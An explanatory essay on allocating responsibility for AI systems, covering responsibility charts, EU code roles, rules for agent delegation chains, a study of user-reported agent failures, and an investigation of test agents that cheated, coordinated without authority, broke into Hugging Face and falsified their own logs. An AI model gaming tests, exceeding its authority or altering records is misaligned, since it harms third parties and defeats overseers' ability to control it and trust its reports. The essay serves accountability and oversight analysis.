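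Checking only a sample of prescriptions makes it much less likely that anyone will catch a particular mistake. If the system wrote 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checked 20, a mistaken prescription would have a 10% chance of being checked, and a 5% chance of being corrected if physicians caught half the mistakes they saw. The purpose of sampling is to find out whether the system has a recurring fault. That works only if somebody has the authority to act on what the checks find, for example by requiring a physician to approve every prescription again until the company has fixed the fault.

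The first stage would also be more informative if each physician wrote down a prescription before seeing the system's. Otherwise, a long run of approvals might mean either that the system prescribes well or that the physicians have stopped checking. The state cannot tell which from the number of patients, so it would do better to relax oversight only after the physicians had also caught some mistakes planted to test them.

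## Assigning responsibility in advance in organisations and chains of AI agents

Before anything goes wrong, an organisation can write down who must act on the results of checks like those in Utah, who may change the system and who may stop it.

### Drawing the network

Porter and colleagues turn the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" into a diagram. The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence of any of these. A labelled line joins the two and shows whether the responsibility is causal, legal, moral or part of a role. An asterisk marks anything an AI system decides, does or fails to do. Under the diagram's rules, an AI system can have tasks but not duties, liability or blame, so investigators who trace a harm to the system have to go on to the people and institutions behind it.

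Porter and colleagues use the example of an imaginary collision at sea. An operator on shore sees that a crewless ship is about to hit another vessel, but he loses the connection before he can steer it away. The ship switches to steering itself. Salt has covered its cameras, its software fails to recognise the vessel in time, and several seafarers die in the collision. Porter and colleagues draw a diagram of the collision's causes, then add duties, liability and finally moral responsibility. Without a connection, the operator cannot be to blame for failing to steer. But when they check whether he had any other choice, they find that he might have been able to warn the other crew, so they add a dashed line to show that possibility.

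If the bank had bought its loan model from another company and the officer had thirty seconds for each file, the chart for the translator's refusal would contain these entries.

| Actor | What it did or failed to do | Duty or task |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Released the model after testing only its overall accuracy | Test the model and disclose its limits |
| Bank | Made the officer's click final | Set up a process that can catch mistakes |
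| Manager | Set the pace at thirty seconds a file | Give the officer what he needs to do his job |
| Model | Recommended refusal | A task only |
| Officer | Left the contracts unread and clicked "refuse" | Catch the model's mistakes |

One line runs from the model maker's release of the model to the recommendation, and another runs from the pace the manager set to the unread contracts. Lines from the recommendation, the unread contracts and the bank's rule about the click all lead to the refusal. The officer has a causal line and a duty, but he had no time to read the contracts. Like the operator on shore, he may have had another option, but telling his manager that nobody could do the job at that pace deserves a dashed line at most.

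The chart is more useful before the bank starts using the model, because it can show a cause that no one has a duty to address. For example, the model maker might assume that the bank will test the model on the bank's unusual applicants, while the bank assumes that the model maker has already done so. Cognitive Work Analysis could also reveal the missing task, but Porter and colleagues' chart shows who would be accountable for it.

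The chart does not show how much each cause contributed. Porter and colleagues also insist that liability and moral responsibility must trace back to people or institutions, unless we accept that responsibility can disappear. This is too strong, because where there is a real responsibility gap, an accurate chart will show causes and duties but no one to blame.

### Four roles in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks providers of the most capable models to assign four kinds of responsibility for large-scale risks. The bank could use the same scheme for its loan model, although the code does not cover that model.

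| Role | What its holders do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The head of lending |
| Risk support and monitoring | Help the owners and track whether their measures work | A team that measures the model's accuracy for each group |
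| Risk assurance | Check independently that the arrangements are adequate | Internal auditors |

Separating the roles is meant to stop people from certifying their own work. A head of lending whose bonus depends on the number of loans, for example, has a reason to think the model is good enough.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must describe in their safety frameworks how they assign responsibility. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The requirement for resources may matter most, because a monitoring team can't do its job without the figures for unusual applicants. But the code assigns roles only within the company that provides the model, and none to an officer at a bank that uses it. The two organisations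 would therefore still need something like Porter and colleagues' chart to connect their duties.

### Passing work to AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools, and can pass parts of a task to other agents. Suppose the bank's agent assembles the translator's file. It gives her foreign contracts to a second agent, which passes them to a third, run by another company, for translation. The third agent mistranslates a two-year contract as a two-month one. The file then makes her income look insecure, and the officer does not see why.

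Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rules for such chains, starting with authority. An agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part needs, so the translating agent could read the contracts but not the translator's bank statements. For sensitive work, permission should last only as long as the task, and the system should withdraw it automatically if the agent behaves suspiciously.

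The second concerns verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent delegate a task only if the result can be checked precisely. Otherwise, the agent should divide the task until each part can be checked that way. Perhaps nobody at the bank can judge a translation from Portuguese, but software could extract the dates and fees from the contracts and compare them with payments into her account.

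The right response to a failure depends on whether it can be undone. If an agent drafts a bad letter, the system can give the job to another agent. If the failed step is serious and irreversible, such as paying out a loan to the wrong person, the system should stop or call a human.

Span of control, a term from management, is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. If agents asked the officer to approve ten steps for each of the 1,000 applications, he would have to give 10,000 approvals in his 40 hours, which leaves 14.4 seconds for each. Tomašev and colleagues suggest interrupting people only when a case is uncertain or important, because people who get constant requests may start to approve them automatically.

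Long chains also make it hard to tell who should be held responsible for a mistake. Under the proposal, the bank would hold the second agent liable for the translation, and the second would seek compensation from the third. The second agent would also send the bank a signed report on the third's work. A signature can prove who sent the report, but not that the sender checked the translation properly.

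Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An AI agent has no legal personality, so in practice the company behind it would have to accept the liability. That protects the bank only if the company can pay. A supplier with €50,000 in assets could promise to cover any loss, but the bank would still bear most of a large one.

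Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments on their proposed framework. They draw on research into human organisations, but agents may behave differently from employees. Their proposal doesn't establish how many agents one person can oversee, whether firebreaks would reduce harm, or whether the extra checks would be worthwhile. Existing software also lacks much of what the framework requires. For example, Tomašev and colleagues say that when an agent marks a task complete under A2A, a Google protocol for communication between agents, the system accepts this without further verification.

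### What users notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find descriptions of failures. It found 6,623 in 4,367 posts. In a small sample that human readers also checked, about 95% of the failures the model flagged were correct, but it found only about two-thirds of those the readers found. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 types and seven groups.

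| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | The agent ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports work it has not done |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | The agent agrees with the user against the evidence |
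| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The agent passes a test without doing what the user wanted |

These are shares of complaints, mostly from programmers, so they do not show how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and judge five types of failure each. The types that participants considered more severe tended to be those they thought harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the 23 types). Five of the 17 people asked about agents bypassing security controls said they had experienced this, compared with 13 of the 16 asked about excessive flattery.

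Participants judged how noticeable a failure would be, but were not tested on whether they noticed one. A person who missed a failure would also report never having experienced it, so the hard-to-notice types may be more common than the answers suggest. This is a problem for any responsibility chart that makes the user the last safeguard, because the user may catch an agent that runs all night without finishing but miss one that has exceeded its authority without obvious signs.

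Before they saw the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of their own. A bank that asked its staff what might go wrong would therefore get an incomplete list, and would do better to show them examples first. The most common long-term remedy participants proposed was to change the agent's instructions, but ignoring explicit instructions was one of the most common failures in the posts, at 13%. Restricting what an agent can do is safer than telling it what not to do, at least where a mistake would be serious.

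### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

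OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone and attack a practice target in a specified way. The test's designers estimate that they unintentionally made 30–40% of the targets impossible to break into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

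OpenAI set the agents' permissions and designed the environment that was supposed to contain them. For the test, it turned off safeguards that block hacking. This makes sense for measuring hacking skill, but it made containing the agents much more important. METR thinks the safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not investigate this. The test also looked reversible, because nothing the agents did to a practice target would matter afterwards, but this was no longer true once they reached another company's systems.

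The agents then created a chain of delegation that no person had authorised. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, parts of which other agents passed on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. In the framework by Tomašev and colleagues, authority starts with a person and narrows as it passes down the chain, but this coordinator assigned work that it had no authority to do itself.

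The break-in also shows a weakness in firebreaks. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but of the 533 already active on their message board when it began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Organisations cannot rely on agents like these to stop and ask for permission. A firebreak would have to be a barrier that somebody else controls, such as a permission that expires unless a person renews it.

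A person could not have supervised the agents by reading what they wrote, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Reading them at ten seconds each would have taken one person more than 194 hours. METR's investigators had to use AI agents to analyse most of the records, and warn that those agents made mistakes. A log is good evidence of who did what only if the agents cannot alter it. Some of the agents under investigation had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined.

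OpenAI could have stopped the attack if its monitoring had caught it in time, as it should have. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), in a letter to the company on behalf of several states, cited a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice for a week. Hugging Face had no part in the test but, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, it detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own.

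METR's findings are much better evidence about the agents than about the people in charge of them. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact confidential information, though METR says any important redactions were explained. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

California has since sued OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. The state calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the community. It wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from practices the state considers risky, rather than award compensation to an injured person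 as in a product liability case.

The suit treats the agents' conduct as OpenAI's responsibility. Its central claim about knowledge is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). This has some support, since METR says that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and one had gained administrator access to an internal system in late June. If the people who approved the July test knew this, they had good reason to expect trouble. If OpenAI discovered it only afterwards, California would have to argue that OpenAI should have looked sooner.

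OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it does little to show that OpenAI could not have foreseen the problem, because a company can expect a problem that its whole industry has identified. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

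OpenAI had already assigned some responsibility in advance. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, a 2025 agreement with California required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Whether that committee could have prevented the break-in depends on whether it had the power to stop an internal test, and whether anyone told it what the agents had done in May and June. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a committee focused on product launches might never have looked at it.

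### Naming a scapegoat in advance

A chart of responsibilities can make unfair blame easier. If the bank writes that the officer is responsible for catching the model's mistakes, it has already assigned him the blame for the next wrongful refusal. Porter and colleagues share this concern and describe a legal counterpart of the moral crumple zone, the "liability sink", who bears the legal consequences because he is the easiest to sue. They point out that only the test driver was held criminally liable for the Uber crash.

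They reply by asking whether the role was fair and whether its holder met the conditions for blame. These are the right questions, but they may not protect the officer. Managers usually draw the chart, and a customer or journalist who reads it after a failure may consider only the name on it.

The bank could reduce the danger by listing the officer's resources beside his duty in the chart. It might specify that he reads every unusual file, has ten minutes for each, sees the separate accuracy figures and can override the model without penalty. It should also specify who must act if these conditions fail. Suppose applications rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and a tenth are still unusual. The unusual files would then take 25 of his 40 hours, leaving him 40 seconds for each ordinary one instead of about a minute and a half. If the chart requires the head of lending to add staff or slow the queue at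 that point, a mistake caused by haste is first of all her failure, though it would look like his under the shorter entry.

The officer should also have a chance to object before the bank adopts the chart, though an employee who fears for his job may sign it anyway. Auditors could learn more from timing his work than from his signature.

The same test applies to firebreaks. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a chain merely to absorb liability, but their second option, asking a person for authorisation, could have that effect. An agent might stop and ask the officer to authorise further work by four other agents that he cannot inspect. If he clicks "yes", the record will show that a person approved everything that followed, although he had no means of judging it. Unless the bank gives him those means and the freedom to refuse, it would be fairer to require the company that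 supplies the agent to accept the liability.

California sued OpenAI rather than an engineer who launched the test, which avoided scapegoating someone who may have had little say over its safeguards. But suing a company does not solve the problem of many hands inside it. Even if a judge orders OpenAI to change its practices, the company will have to decide who may approve such a test, who monitors it, and who can shut it down.
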